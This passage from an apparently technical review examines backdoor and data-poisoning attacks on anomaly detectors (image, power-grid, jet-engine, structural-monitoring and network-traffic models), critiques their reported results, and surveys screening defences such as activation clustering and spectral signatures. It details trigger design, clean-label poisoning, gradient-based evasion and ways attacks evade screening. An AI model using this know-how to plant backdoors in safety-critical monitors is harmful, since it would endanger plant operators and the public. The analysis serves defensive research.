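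| CIFAR-10 | 0.774 | 0.777 | 0.675 | 0.724 |

A customer would hardly notice the drop in AUC on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the AUC fell by ten points from an already poor level, and with cars as the normal class it fell from 0.85 to 0.70. A detector that mistakes so many ordinary anomalies for normal images will also miss many triggered ones, whether or not it responds to the trigger. Clustering the labelled anomalies may be part of the cause, since new anomalies might not fall into the same cluster.

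The AUC does not measure how many anomalies without the trigger a detector misses at its actual threshold. The researchers do not report recall, but another of their tests provides a rough substitute.

### One square, or a square in the wrong place

The researchers also tried a single white square in the lower right corner (a quarter of the trigger) and a white square in an entirely different position. The table shows the results averaged over the ten normal classes.

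| Collection | All four corner squares | One corner square | Square elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 39.0% | 4.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 16.9% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 87.9% | 45.7% |

Results for one corner square varied widely around the averages. On MNIST, the square hid 98.6% of anomalies when the normal digit was 1 or 2 but only 1.2% when it was 3. Some networks apparently learned to rely on that one corner and others on several corners together. An attacker cannot easily predict which will happen, so a real-world trigger that is partly covered or out of frame might fail.

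A square in the wrong place should have no effect. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it had very little, which is good evidence that the attack's success there comes from the trigger. On CIFAR-10 it hid nearly half of the anomalies, whereas clean detectors missed 26.6% of anomalies with the real trigger. With cats as the normal class, the misplaced square hid 74% and the full trigger hid 76%, so the trigger itself contributed almost nothing. The misplaced square may partly activate the backdoor, but more probably the CIFAR-10 detectors miss many anomalies of every kind. In that case, only about 41 points of the 86.7% success rate on CIFAR-10 are due to the trigger.

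On CIFAR-10, one square also worked slightly better than four. For deer, the figures are 99.0% with one square and 82.8% with four. It is hard to see why part of the trigger would work better than the whole, unless the tests used different training runs.

### Moving the threshold

If triggered anomalies landed just inside the sphere, the operator could catch them by shrinking the sphere slightly. The researchers tested this by multiplying the threshold by factors from 0 to 2.

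Changing the threshold did not help. On MNIST, detection of ordinary anomalies stayed good when the threshold was multiplied by factors from 0.3 to 1.1, but more than 87% of the triggered anomalies passed throughout that range. Most of them must therefore have scored less than a third of the original threshold, well inside the region of normal images. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's success rate was over 93% for factors from 0.5 to 1.9. On CIFAR-10, it was over 70% for factors from 0.5 to 1.1, though the detectors there were too weak to have a good threshold.

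The researchers report that the AUC changed with the threshold, but an AUC calculated from scores does not depend on the threshold. They may have calculated it from the detector's verdicts instead. It would then equal the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images passed, which does change with the threshold. The conclusion would still hold in that case.

### Two nearly identical columns

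The researchers also tested two subtler triggers from earlier work on classifiers, again on anomalies with false labels. Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and WaNet bends the image slightly. Both did badly, with average success rates of 4.92% on MNIST and 30.44% on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that such triggers are hard to adapt to anomaly detection.

Those averages are the same for both triggers, and for 27 of the 30 normal classes, the AUC and the success rate also match across the two triggers to two decimal places. Detectors trained on different triggers would not normally produce identical figures for even one class. The most likely explanation is a mistake in copying the results or running the experiment, such as applying the same trigger twice.

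The comparison with subtle triggers is therefore of little use. The error does not directly affect the columns for the clean detector, the marked normal images and the full attack, and the figures in those columns vary plausibly between classes. But all the numbers come from one paper and one codebase, and an independent replication would make the split between data and training much more convincing.

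### Newer detectors

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a different kind of distance-based detector as the dominant practical approach in industrial inspection. The detector cuts pictures of intact products into patches, turns each patch into features and stores the features in a memory bank. It scores a new patch by its distance to the closest stored entry. In the version the paper studies, a large pretrained network supplies the features without further training, and the memory bank comes from only a few pictures.

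Such a detector works much like the toy water monitor, but it compares patches instead of readings. If nobody trains the network, there is no training objective for the additions in *BadSAD* to change. Marked normal pictures would put white corners into the memory bank, but a crack in the middle of the picture would still be far from every stored patch. Adding a picture of the crack would hide it with or without the squares, so this would be poisoning but not a backdoor. This reasoning assumes that a patch's features depend mainly on the patch itself. Large image networks also mix in information from the rest of the picture, so a trigger in the corner might have some influence on the features of patches elsewhere. The supplier of the pretrained network could still build in a backdoor, as with the tampered encoders described earlier.

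The attacks in the 2025 paper alter images while the detector is in use and do not affect its training. The usual methods of calculating such alterations are hard to apply to a detector that picks the closest stored entry, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate the distance score and used it to calculate the alterations.

Work on video has also concentrated on evasion. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Karim and Yilmaz (2025) used full knowledge of video detection models to hide anomalies from them with a success rate of up to 99%, so an attacker with that much knowledge has little need for a backdoor.

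*MirGuard* (2025) covers graph-based intrusion detectors, which examine how the programs, files and connections on a computer affect one another. Its poisoning attacks use no trigger, but alter a share of the nodes and links in the training graph, or swap features between nodes, to disrupt what the detector learns. Other attacks in the paper link malicious nodes to harmless ones during detection so that they look alike. A particular arrangement of such links could in principle serve as a trigger, but nobody seems to have published a backdoor attack on a graph anomaly detector, or on the video and memory-bank detectors.

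## Triggers in classifiers used as anomaly detectors

A classifier trains on labelled examples, so an attacker can use false labels to teach it directly which inputs to treat as normal. Engineers use classifiers to detect anomalies in two ways. Some train a classifier on several kinds of normal input and treat a low-confidence prediction as a sign of an anomaly. Others collect examples of faults and train the classifier to tell them apart from normal operation.

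### Uncertainty as the anomaly score

Suppose a ten-class classifier's anomaly score is, as before, one minus the highest class probability. If that probability is 0.3 for an unfamiliar picture, the picture scores 0.7, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm. An attacker wants the trigger to increase the probability to, say, 0.97, which would lower the score to 0.03.

Ordinary training can produce this effect. A classifier usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the labelled class. If the attacker adds the trigger to the unfamiliar picture and labels it "car", raising p from 0.3 to 0.97 cuts the loss from 1.20 to 0.03. Fitting the false label therefore also lowers the anomaly score. In the distance-based detectors, by contrast, learning a trigger on normal pictures did little to reduce the training loss.

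Taghavi and Mirzaei exploit this in their attack, BATOD. The attacker has access to 10% of the training data. Those data contain no anomalies, so the attacker distorts normal images to make stand-in outliers. The attacker then computes triggers on a substitute for the victim's model, adds them to the outliers and labels the results as known classes.

An auditor might not object to such samples, because developers often add distorted copies of images to a training set to make a classifier more tolerant of distortion. A distorted car labeled "car" would look routine and be harder to spot than one labeled "bicycle".

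BATOD also has a second kind of trigger, which makes normal images look anomalous. The classifier has no "unknown" class, so an attacker can't just give images that label. In principle, the attacker could put the same trigger on images labeled at random across all ten classes. The classifier could not predict these labels, so it would minimize its loss by giving each class a probability of 0.1, which would make the anomaly score 0.9. These triggers don't hide anomalies by themselves, but an attacker could use them to flood operators with false alarms until the operators raised the threshold or stopped responding.

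### An AUC near zero

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the detector backdoored with BATOD had an AUC of 0.841 without triggers and 0.023 with them. With older backdoor attacks, including BadNets, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.60 when their triggers were present.

At an AUC of 0.023, the normal image scores higher than the anomaly in 977 of 1,000 pairs. The detector still separates the two almost perfectly, but with the scores reversed. An operator who raised the alarm at low scores would catch nearly every triggered anomaly but misclassify every input without a trigger.

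An attacker who wants to hide anomalies needs less than the reversal. The table shows three normal inputs and three anomalies for a made-up detector with a threshold of 0.3.

| Triggers | Scores of normal inputs | Scores of anomalies | AUC | Anomalies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |
| On anomalies only | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 | 0.56 | 3 of 3 |
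| On both | 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |

Every anomaly is already hidden at an AUC of 0.56. Adding triggers to normal inputs lowers the AUC to zero and causes three false alarms, but it hides no more anomalies. The older attacks, with AUCs around 0.5, may therefore have hidden many anomalies too. For example, if triggered anomalies had the same distribution of scores as normal images, the AUC would be 0.5, and a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms would catch only 5% of the triggered anomalies.

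An AUC of 0.5 can also arise when half of the anomalies score above every normal image and the other half score below every normal image, in which case the detector would catch half of the anomalies. Only the attack success rate at a fixed threshold distinguishes these cases, so the gap between 0.023 and 0.44 is weak evidence that BATOD conceals anomalies better than the older attacks do.

The paper gives two different AUCs for one of the two kinds of trigger used alone, 0.198 in one table and 0.025 in another. If the lower figure is right, that kind accounts for almost all of the attack's effect, but if the higher one is right, the other kind adds a good deal.

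Taghavi and Mirzaei also applied seven repair methods, which are meant to remove a backdoor from a trained model. After repair, the AUC with the triggers present was still only 0.092 to 0.158. Even after the most successful repair, normal images scored as more anomalous than actual anomalies in 84% of pairs.

### Would the triggers fool a clean detector?

In the main text and appendix, Taghavi and Mirzaei report no test of their triggers on a detector trained without poisoned samples. This omission matters more than it did in the water-network experiment, where Walita and colleagues' trigger was a fixed combination of pump and valve states. BATOD uses a model to calculate its triggers, and triggers calculated this way can fool a detector that nobody has tampered with.

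The standard method is projected gradient descent, which alters an image in many small steps. To hide an anomaly x, each step computes

x′ = x − α · sign(∇s(x)),

where ∇s(x) shows how the anomaly score changes with each pixel and α is the size of the step. Every pixel moves slightly in the direction that lowers the score. To make a normal image look anomalous, the minus becomes a plus. A limit on the total change, often 8 of the 255 brightness levels, keeps the alteration hard to see.

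*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested this attack on existing detectors, including several that their developers had hardened. Almost all of them did worse than chance within the limit of 8 levels. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) found the same with attacks of 1,000 steps. It reported that the best earlier result under attack on one standard pair of image collections was an AUC of 0.378. None of these detectors contained a backdoor. Mirzaei is also one of BATOD's two authors, and the paper with Mathis appeared two months before the one on BATOD.

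An AUC near zero on triggered images therefore does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The results after repair could mean that a backdoor survived all seven methods, or that the triggers work mainly by evasion and the methods had little to remove.

There is reason to think that poisoning contributes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, like Mirzaei and Mathis, calculated their alterations on the detector they were attacking. Taghavi and Mirzaei calculated theirs on a substitute, and alterations often become less effective when they are moved to another model. How much less effective depends on how alike the models are, so running the same triggered images through a clean detector is still necessary to settle whether poisoning contributes. The results could usefully be reported following the pattern of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who altered only the normal images, only the anomalies, and then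 both.

### Faults in a simulated power grid

When the training data include labelled faults, the attacker does not need stand-ins. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) attacked a detector trained on such data, using a simulated electricity network with 123 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. Controllers keep the network's voltage within about 5% of its nominal value. The researchers simulated normal operation as well as voltages that were too high or too low at every bus.

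Their detector compares measurements with written descriptions. One network maps the state of the grid to a point in a latent space, and another maps descriptions of normal operation and of various faults to points in the same space. Training moves each state closer to its own description and further from the others. The detector classifies a new state by the closest description, and any result other than "no fault" amounts to an alarm.

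An autoencoder generates the trigger by slightly altering the measurements it receives, rather than adding a fixed pattern. This generator trains together with the detector, and its objective rewards outputs that the detector matches to the "no fault" description and penalises large changes. During training, the attacker passes only normal records through the generator and keeps their true labels, so this is clean-label poisoning. Later, the attacker passes measurements of a real fault through the generator before they reach the detector. *Continual Backdoor Training*, the study of network traffic, used a similar generator.

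This attacker needs a good deal of access. They must control some of the grid's devices, take part in the training or at least receive its error figures, and sit between the sensors and the detector when the fault occurs.

| Performance without triggers | Clean detector | Backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| F1 score | 0.88 | 0.84 |

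A buyer might not notice the difference, because with a few hundred test records for each detector, chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap in accuracy.

Jean and Kuniyilh varied the share of poisoned records from 10% to 40%. They report that the attack worked even at 10% and grew stronger as the share increased, but they show this only in charts of F1 scores and give no attack success rate. A low F1 score for one type of fault may not mean that the detector classified the fault as normal. If the detector mistook a high voltage for a low one, the score would fall just as far, but the detector would still raise an alarm.

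In the researchers' charts, the F1 score for "no fault" stayed steady, although it should fall if many triggered faults pass as normal. Suppose a test contains 100 normal records and 100 triggered faults, and 80 of the faults pass as normal. Even if the detector recognises every normal record, only 100 of its 180 "no fault" verdicts are correct, and the F1 score for that class falls to 0.71. The steady score makes sense if the researchers left triggered faults out of the calculation. Otherwise, the detector may have classified many of them as a different type of fault.

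The clean detector wasn't tested on the generator's output either. That test would be especially informative here because the generator learns to make measurements resemble normal operation, which might fool any detector. The clean-label design makes this more likely. The detector learns from the poisoned records that altered normal records are normal, and the toy water monitor could learn that too and still catch all pollution. Something else must make the detector miss real faults, and it could be the generator's alterations rather than a backdoor in the detector.

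### A cold reading in an aircraft engine

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports an attack success rate and comes closer to explaining it. The study uses C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated data on jet-engine wear. Its model is trained by federated learning, in which several operators train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of their data. A dishonest operator trains the model to classify an engine as not faulty when the trigger is present. The trigger is a single temperature value, 3.5 standard deviations below average, at the end of the recording.

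The attack succeeded in 94.9% of cases on average. The model's typical error on ordinary data was 16.86, compared with 16.59 after honest training, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The participant's updates weren't unusually large, so defences based on update size would not have flagged them.

The paper attributes this success to the choice of sensor. Temperature is already a strong indicator of wear, and the model treats an unusually low value as a sign that the engine is running cold and is therefore less likely to be close to failure. This persuasively explains why the attack is hard to spot, but it also suggests that a clean model would tend to make the same prediction. The backdoor accounts for only the part of the 94.9% that exceeds a clean model's rate on the same altered recordings.

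### An object on a metal plate

Both of these attacks alter measurements after a sensor has taken them. CEA-List, a French public research institute, instead tried to trigger a backdoor by placing an object on the monitored structure. Its experiment involved structural health monitoring (SHM), which uses permanently attached sensors to look for damage in rails, bridges and the like. A ring of piezoelectric sensors sent vibrations through a metal plate and recorded them, and a neural network estimated the position and radius of any defect.

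The estimated radius serves as the anomaly score. *Deceiving Defect Detection*, the slides from a workshop in Paris in September 2025, sets the threshold at 1 mm, below which nobody would need to intervene. The researchers had 1,810 simulated records and 272 from experiments. They added a copy of each record with the trigger in it, and in the copy's label they kept the defect's position but changed its radius to zero. Half of the resulting records were therefore poisoned.

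The attack worked well with digital triggers, which the researchers added to the data. A fixed trigger brought the estimated radius below 1 mm in 98.2% of cases, and a varying one did so in 85.7%.

The physical object was harder to use because it disturbs the vibrations, as the defect does. A pair of glasses in a photograph changes only the pixels it covers, but an object on a plate can affect what every sensor receives. In training, the model then got conflicting evidence about where defects were. The standard training objective is

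position error² + β × radius error²,

where β sets the weight of the radius. For the triggered records, the researchers dropped the position error, so the model learned only to report a radius of zero. This solution requires control of the training objective as well as the data.

Even so, the physical trigger brought only 51.8% of the estimates below 1 mm, although it reduced all of them. The attack worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the sensors, but failed when one lay in the other's shadow. The altered training also appears to have raised the average radius error on data without the trigger from 1.51 mm to 2.06 mm, an increase of about a third that the slides describe as slight.

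CEA-List's *SHM*, a statement from June 2026, reports better results: the attack succeeded in over 80% of physical cases and over 90% of digital ones, and the model behaved normally on ordinary data. It doesn't explain the improvement. The slides had predicted a high success rate for an attacker who knows where to put the object, so better placement may account for some of it. The slides also proposed a better way to balance the two parts of the training objective. The team was then still preparing a paper, and the statement doesn't give the number of trials.

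CEA-List's statement doesn't report how a clean model judges the same defects with the object in place. An object that disturbs the vibrations could also hide a defect from a clean model, or make it look larger. The clean model's average error of 1.51 mm also exceeds the 1 mm threshold, so it may sometimes dismiss a small defect even without the object. Champneys, Green and Morales (2021), in *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack*, showed that small, deliberate alterations can deceive monitoring models that have no backdoor. However, those alterations were calculated for the purpose, and an object on a plate is much cruder. A fixed digital trigger that succeeds 98.2% of the time after training on a radius of zero is probably a real backdoor, but the physical result is less certain.

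The work seems to be new in using a trigger that acts through vibrations in the structure itself. CEA-List describes it as the first experimental demonstration of its kind in the world, which can only be true in this narrow sense because earlier work also used physical triggers. Gu and colleagues put a yellow note on a real stop sign in 2017, and *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday objects to trigger backdoors in face recognition. *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems* uses light as a trigger in the inspection of laser welds, which is closer to structural monitoring.

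In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that triggers become much less effective when their position or appearance differs from that in the training images. An attacker can train with triggers in many positions, but CEA-List's varied digital trigger was less reliable than its fixed one. On a real bridge, the attacker would also have to place the object without knowing exactly where the next crack will form.

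### What labels give the attacker and the defender

With false labels, an attacker can directly train the classifier to treat anomalies with the trigger as normal. In the *BadSAD* experiments, ordinary training on falsely labelled anomalies therefore hid far more anomalies than training on normal images with the trigger. A labelled dataset also contains real faults, so the attacker can add the trigger to those and doesn't have to guess what a future fault will look like.

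Very few false labels can be enough to make a classifier fail on one class. Dahme (2026) studied a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound, using about 9,600 recordings in six classes. Relabelling trucks as cars made the model fail on trucks when fewer than 0.5% of the training labels (at most about 48 recordings) were false. Dahme tested this both without a trigger and with one, a small patch in the picture of the sound's frequencies. This model isn't an anomaly detector, but a classifier trained on faults and normal operation learns from its labels in the same way.

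False labels also leave evidence that an auditor can find. If a share q of the labels is false and an expert checks m records at random, the chance of finding at least one false label is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false label, the expert must check five records if half of the labels are false, as in the CEA-List experiment, 29 if a tenth are, and about 600 if 0.5% are. One false label doesn't prove an attack, because honest mistakes are common, but several of the same kind would justify a closer look. The expert must also be able to judge the records. Anyone can recognize a truck by sight or sound, but only someone who knows what was done to the plate can tell that a radius of zero is false.

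Checks of this kind don't help when an outside trainer hands over only the finished model. In that case, the customer's own labelled faults are more useful. A customer with only normal data can measure false alarms but not recall. With labelled faults, the customer can measure recall for each type of fault. That should expose Dahme's attack without a trigger, because the model fails on trucks in general, even if trucks are too rare for the failure to affect overall accuracy much.

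Kim and colleagues cite this kind of testing as a reason for attackers to avoid false labels in industrial plants, since users would probably notice the mismatch before deploying the model. The argument holds if the test set includes poisoned records, for instance because the operator drew it from the same tampered data. The model would then classify a triggered fault as normal, while an engineer checking the record would see a fault. If the test set is clean, the false labels in the training data cause no mismatch.

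An operator with labelled faults can also test a suspected trigger, such as a maintenance flag, by setting it on a few hundred recorded faults and counting how many the detector still catches. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* lists a test on triggered data as one of only two signals left to a defender in its experiment. The other is how far one participant's whole update lies from everyone else's. The operator should also run the flagged faults through an independently trained detector, since the flag may cause even a detector without a backdoor to miss faults. The test takes little effort but requires a good guess at the trigger, which is harder to make when a generator like Jean and Kuniyilh's alters each record differently.

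## Screening the training data

An operator who holds the training data can search for poisoned samples without guessing the trigger. Two well-known methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, come from research on image classifiers, whose training examples have many labels. Much of what makes these methods work is missing when every example is labeled "normal". For a detector trained on such data, checks based on how the monitored plant or network behaves may be more suitable.

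### Activation clustering

A backdoored classifier can give the same answer for different reasons. It recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by its own features, but it calls a stop sign with a yellow note a speed limit because of the note. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used this difference to find poisoned samples:

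1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations (the output values) of its last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by label and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every example to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether the split is genuine. If it is, remove the suspect cluster and retrain.

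The defender needs the last step because k-means always produces two clusters, even in clean data. The silhouette score is one way to judge the split. If an example lies at an average distance a from the others in its own cluster and b from those in the other cluster, its score is (b − a)/max(a, b). With a = 1 and b = 4 the score is 0.75, and with b = 1.1 it is only 0.09. If the average score over all the examples is high, two clusters describe the data well, and the defender treats the smaller one as poisoned.

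With a tenth of the handwritten digits poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of them correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The silhouette score was less reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, but across ten classes, the poisoned ones scored 0.09 to 0.33 and the clean ones 0.07 to 0.11. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison.

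They therefore preferred a slower test, which retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then uses the new network to classify that cluster. The new network classifies poisoned stop signs labelled "speed limit" as stop signs.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a method that searches for a direction in latent space instead of a cluster. If the poisoned samples lie to one side of the clean ones, they increase the spread of the data in that direction. The method finds the direction of greatest spread and removes the samples farthest from the center along it.

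Let R(xᵢ) be the network's representation of sample xᵢ, and R̄ the average over all samples with the same label. Subtracting R̄ from each representation and stacking the results gives a matrix. Its top singular vector, v, has length 1 and points in the direction of greatest spread. Each sample's outlier score is its squared projection onto v:

τᵢ = [(R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v]².

A defender who expects at most k poisoned samples removes the 1.5k with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

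Suppose 5 of 100 samples are poisoned and lie 10 units away from the clean ones, in a direction in which the clean samples have a variance of 1. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance in that direction, raising it to 5.75. Even if the clean data vary most in another direction, with a variance of 4, v still points towards the poison. A sample at the middle of the clean group then scores 0.25, and one at the middle of the poisoned group scores 90.25.

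If the poison lies only 3 units away, it raises the variance in its direction to just 1.43. The vector v then follows the natural variation, and the method removes the most extreme clean samples.

Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. In the example this requires a distance of about 22, so the method can succeed at distances much smaller than the proof requires. With 1% poison the required distance rises to 49, so using less poison helps the attacker.

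On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 made a network misclassify more than 90% of images containing the trigger. Removing the suspect images and retraining the network brought the rate to within one percentage point of a clean network's. The method failed on raw pixels because the trigger was prominent enough to detect only in the trained network's representations of the images.

### When poisoned and clean samples mix

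Both methods work only if the poisoned samples lie apart from the clean ones in latent space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed attacks that prevent this. Their attacker adds the trigger to a set of images but leaves the true label on half or more of them, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and must combine it with the rest of the picture. The attacker also uses weakened and varied versions of the trigger in the training images, and uses the full version only after training. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each method removed.

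| Method | BadNets | New attack, patch trigger | New attack, blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 10% | 13% |

The new attacks still succeeded 62% to 98% of the time after either defence, but they became easier to detect when the researchers raised the number of mislabelled images from 150 to 1,000.

Activation clustering also performed poorly against older attacks not designed to defeat it. Qi and colleagues tested it on six of these attacks, and it removed none of the poisoned samples in two and about a third in three others.

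Clean-label attacks on images are similarly hard to detect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral signatures method flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the 100, even though the researchers had specified which class to search. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested activation clustering on four clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rate of one from 91% to 4% but left the other three at 89% to 94%.

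### What a single label takes away

Chen and colleagues attribute their success to the resemblance between poisoned samples and the class they came from. The network has learned to tell that class from the target class, so its internal representations keep the two apart. Its training did not require it to learn differences within a class. A detector trained only on normal data sees a single class, so all the differences in its training data are of this kind.

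Spectral signatures become less reliable for a related reason. A classifier learns to amplify the trigger because the trigger predicts the label. When all the training data has the same label, the trigger has no label to predict, and the earlier calculation with the cracked part suggests that ordinary training would weaken the network's response to it. Distance-based detectors also pull all their training data towards one centre, which produces some of the mixing of poisoned and clean data that Qi and colleagues had to engineer.

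K-means would still split the data into two clusters, but probably by day and night, or by whether the pumps are running. A small cluster might be maintenance periods. The retraining test can't show whether a cluster is poisoned, because there is no other label the model could assign to it. An operator could retrain the detector without the cluster and check whether it flags the cluster as anomalous, but it would also flag a rare, harmless operating mode.

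Screening may work better for autoencoders, because the network has to carry some information about a trigger through its compressed layer to rebuild it. Tran and colleagues suggest that their method could use an autoencoder's representations as input, although they experimented only with classifiers. Walita and colleagues considered activation clustering suitable for their water-network detector but did not test it. They assumed that an outside company had trained the model, but a dishonest company could withhold the poisoned records.

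*SAGE* depends less on the original labels. It starts from a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, by default 20 clean and two poisoned. It compares every other training image with these in a latent space and removes the image if at least half of the similarity-weighted vote is "poisoned". This reduced the success rate of the four clean-label backdoors from about 90–94% to 13–46%.

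The method needs confirmed clean examples that cover the full variety of normal data. In tests on poisoning without triggers, Han and colleagues lost about 200 clean images when these examples came evenly from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. A plant operator would presumably need confirmed clean records from each operating mode. The operator would also need at least one confirmed poisoned record and a network that measures similarity between plant records, so the method seems more useful for cleaning up after an incident than for preventing one.

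### Listing combinations of states

Where pumps and valves report only "on" or "off", an operator can list every combination of states in the training data and compare it with a list from a trusted earlier period. Walita and colleagues used a trigger combination that normal operation never produced, so the comparison would show it as new.

Counting how often each combination occurs would not by itself expose the trigger. At 5% poisoning, the trigger appears in about 2,400 of 48,107 records, while the 88 genuine combinations average about 520 each. Without an earlier list for comparison, the trigger would look like one of the plant's more common states.

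An operator with no trusted earlier data can check a combination against the flow meters and the plant's control rules to see whether it is physically possible. But a trigger can be physically possible too. For one controller in the water network, the trigger was all three pumps being on, which an engineer might well accept. Someone therefore has to investigate each new combination.

The attacker's edits can also leave traces. In Walita and colleagues' standard variant, the 31 sensor readings of each copied record appear twice in the data, so a search for duplicates would find them. The improved variant alters records chosen at random, so pumps seem to switch state for 15 minutes and then switch back without any change in the flow. An attacker could avoid this by altering long unbroken stretches of records.

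### Comparing batches over time

An operator who retrains regularly can compare each new batch of data with older ones. Useful quantities to compare include the number of records, the share of records in each combination of states, the average reading of each sensor, and the correlation between sensors whose readings normally rise and fall together.

The operator should compare each new batch with a fixed early batch. Suppose an attacker moves the centre of the data by a tenth of a radius each week. The weekly shift may be no larger than the usual variation, but after 20 weeks the centre will be 2 radii from where it was in the first week. Wear and changing seasons also move the data, so the operator needs independent evidence of what caused the shift, such as a maintenance log or the readings of a similar machine.

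The table applies these checks to attacks described earlier. The entries are inferences from how the researchers made their poisoned data, not test results.

| Tampering | Check that should reveal it | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Polluted water labelled normal, with the flag | Recalculate labels from the water-quality standard | An anomaly that breaks no single limit |
| Unused pump and valve states | List new or impossible combinations | No trusted earlier data |
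| Mismatched flow meters | Track the correlation between the meters | Engineers don't know which readings belong together |
| 200 variants of each of 50 log sequences | Search for near-identical sequences | Logs that naturally repeat themselves |
| White squares on normal images | Look at a sample, or average each batch | A fainter trigger |
| Gradual shift of the centre | Compare with a fixed early batch | Genuine changes of the same size |
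| Triggers from a generator | Perhaps a correlation check | Small changes that differ between records |

For the log sequences, and for *BadSAD* in its full form, the check helps only if the customer can see the outside trainer's data.

### Training that tolerates contamination

A defender can also accept that some poison will remain and try to limit its effect. One simple approach is to train a detector, discard the training records with the highest anomaly scores, and train again. This should remove a few stray anomalies mislabelled as normal. It should do little against a backdoor that the first detector has already learned, since the poisoned records then have low scores. It may also discard records of rare normal operation and so cause false alarms later.

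Another approach limits how many models each record can influence. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that the guarantee is weak. With 250 parts, the method could guarantee the answers for half of CIFAR-10 against only nine added or deleted samples. The water-network example involves thousands of poisoned records.

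For a plant, it might be better to split the data by month or by source. Someone who tampered with one month's records would then affect only one model, whereas a random split would spread the tampered records across all of them. The drawback is that each model learns only part of the plant's normal behaviour, so a model trained on January's data may raise false alarms in July.

Other methods change the training itself so that the network does not learn the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes several for image models, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, which aims to train a clean model on poisoned data. But *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy backdoors. Experiments have also shown that most unsupervised models, which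 train without labels, are vulnerable to some form of poisoning, according to *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025).

### A defence for security data

Severi and colleagues designed a screening method for classifiers that separate malicious from benign network traffic or software. They assume clean-label poisoning, which puts all the poison in the benign class.

The method first uses a decision tree to pick the features that best separate the two classes, since an effective trigger usually relies on such features. It picks 4 of about 1,100 features for traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for software. It then clusters the benign samples using only these features. Poisoned samples share the trigger's values, so they tend to fall into a few small clusters.

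To find those clusters, the defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on it together with all the malicious samples. The defender measures the model's error on every other cluster, adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest error to the training set, and repeats. Poisoned clusters should have higher error and so remain among the last candidates. After adding 80% of the clusters, the defender either discards the rest or patches them by replacing the values of their most important features with values from the accepted data.

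On botnet traffic, with 0.1% to 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack on one type of model succeeded 51% to 88% of the time without a defence. Discarding the suspect clusters reduced the success rate to between 0% and 6%, with F1 scores of 86% to 97% on ordinary data. With patching, the attack still succeeded up to 11% of the time, but the F1 score stayed above 90%.

On malicious software, discarding reduced the attack's success rate from 25–99% to 6–21%. Patching did badly; with 2% poison, the attack succeeded 68% of the time after patching, compared with 59% without a defence.

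These are good results against clean-label poison, but the method depends on malicious examples to guide the choice of features and to give the model something to compare the benign clusters with. A detector trained only on normal data has no such examples. A defender could instead train a detector on the largest cluster and rank the others by anomaly score, but this would rank unusual harmless behaviour last, along with the poison. The method is better suited to intrusion detectors that have labelled attacks, such as the one in *Continual Backdoor Training*.

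Severi and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features in the trigger, which would scatter the poisoned samples but probably weaken the attack. One of their subtler triggers evaded a neural network that nobody had poisoned, and cleaning the training data cannot stop that kind of evasion.

### CatBack and outlier detection

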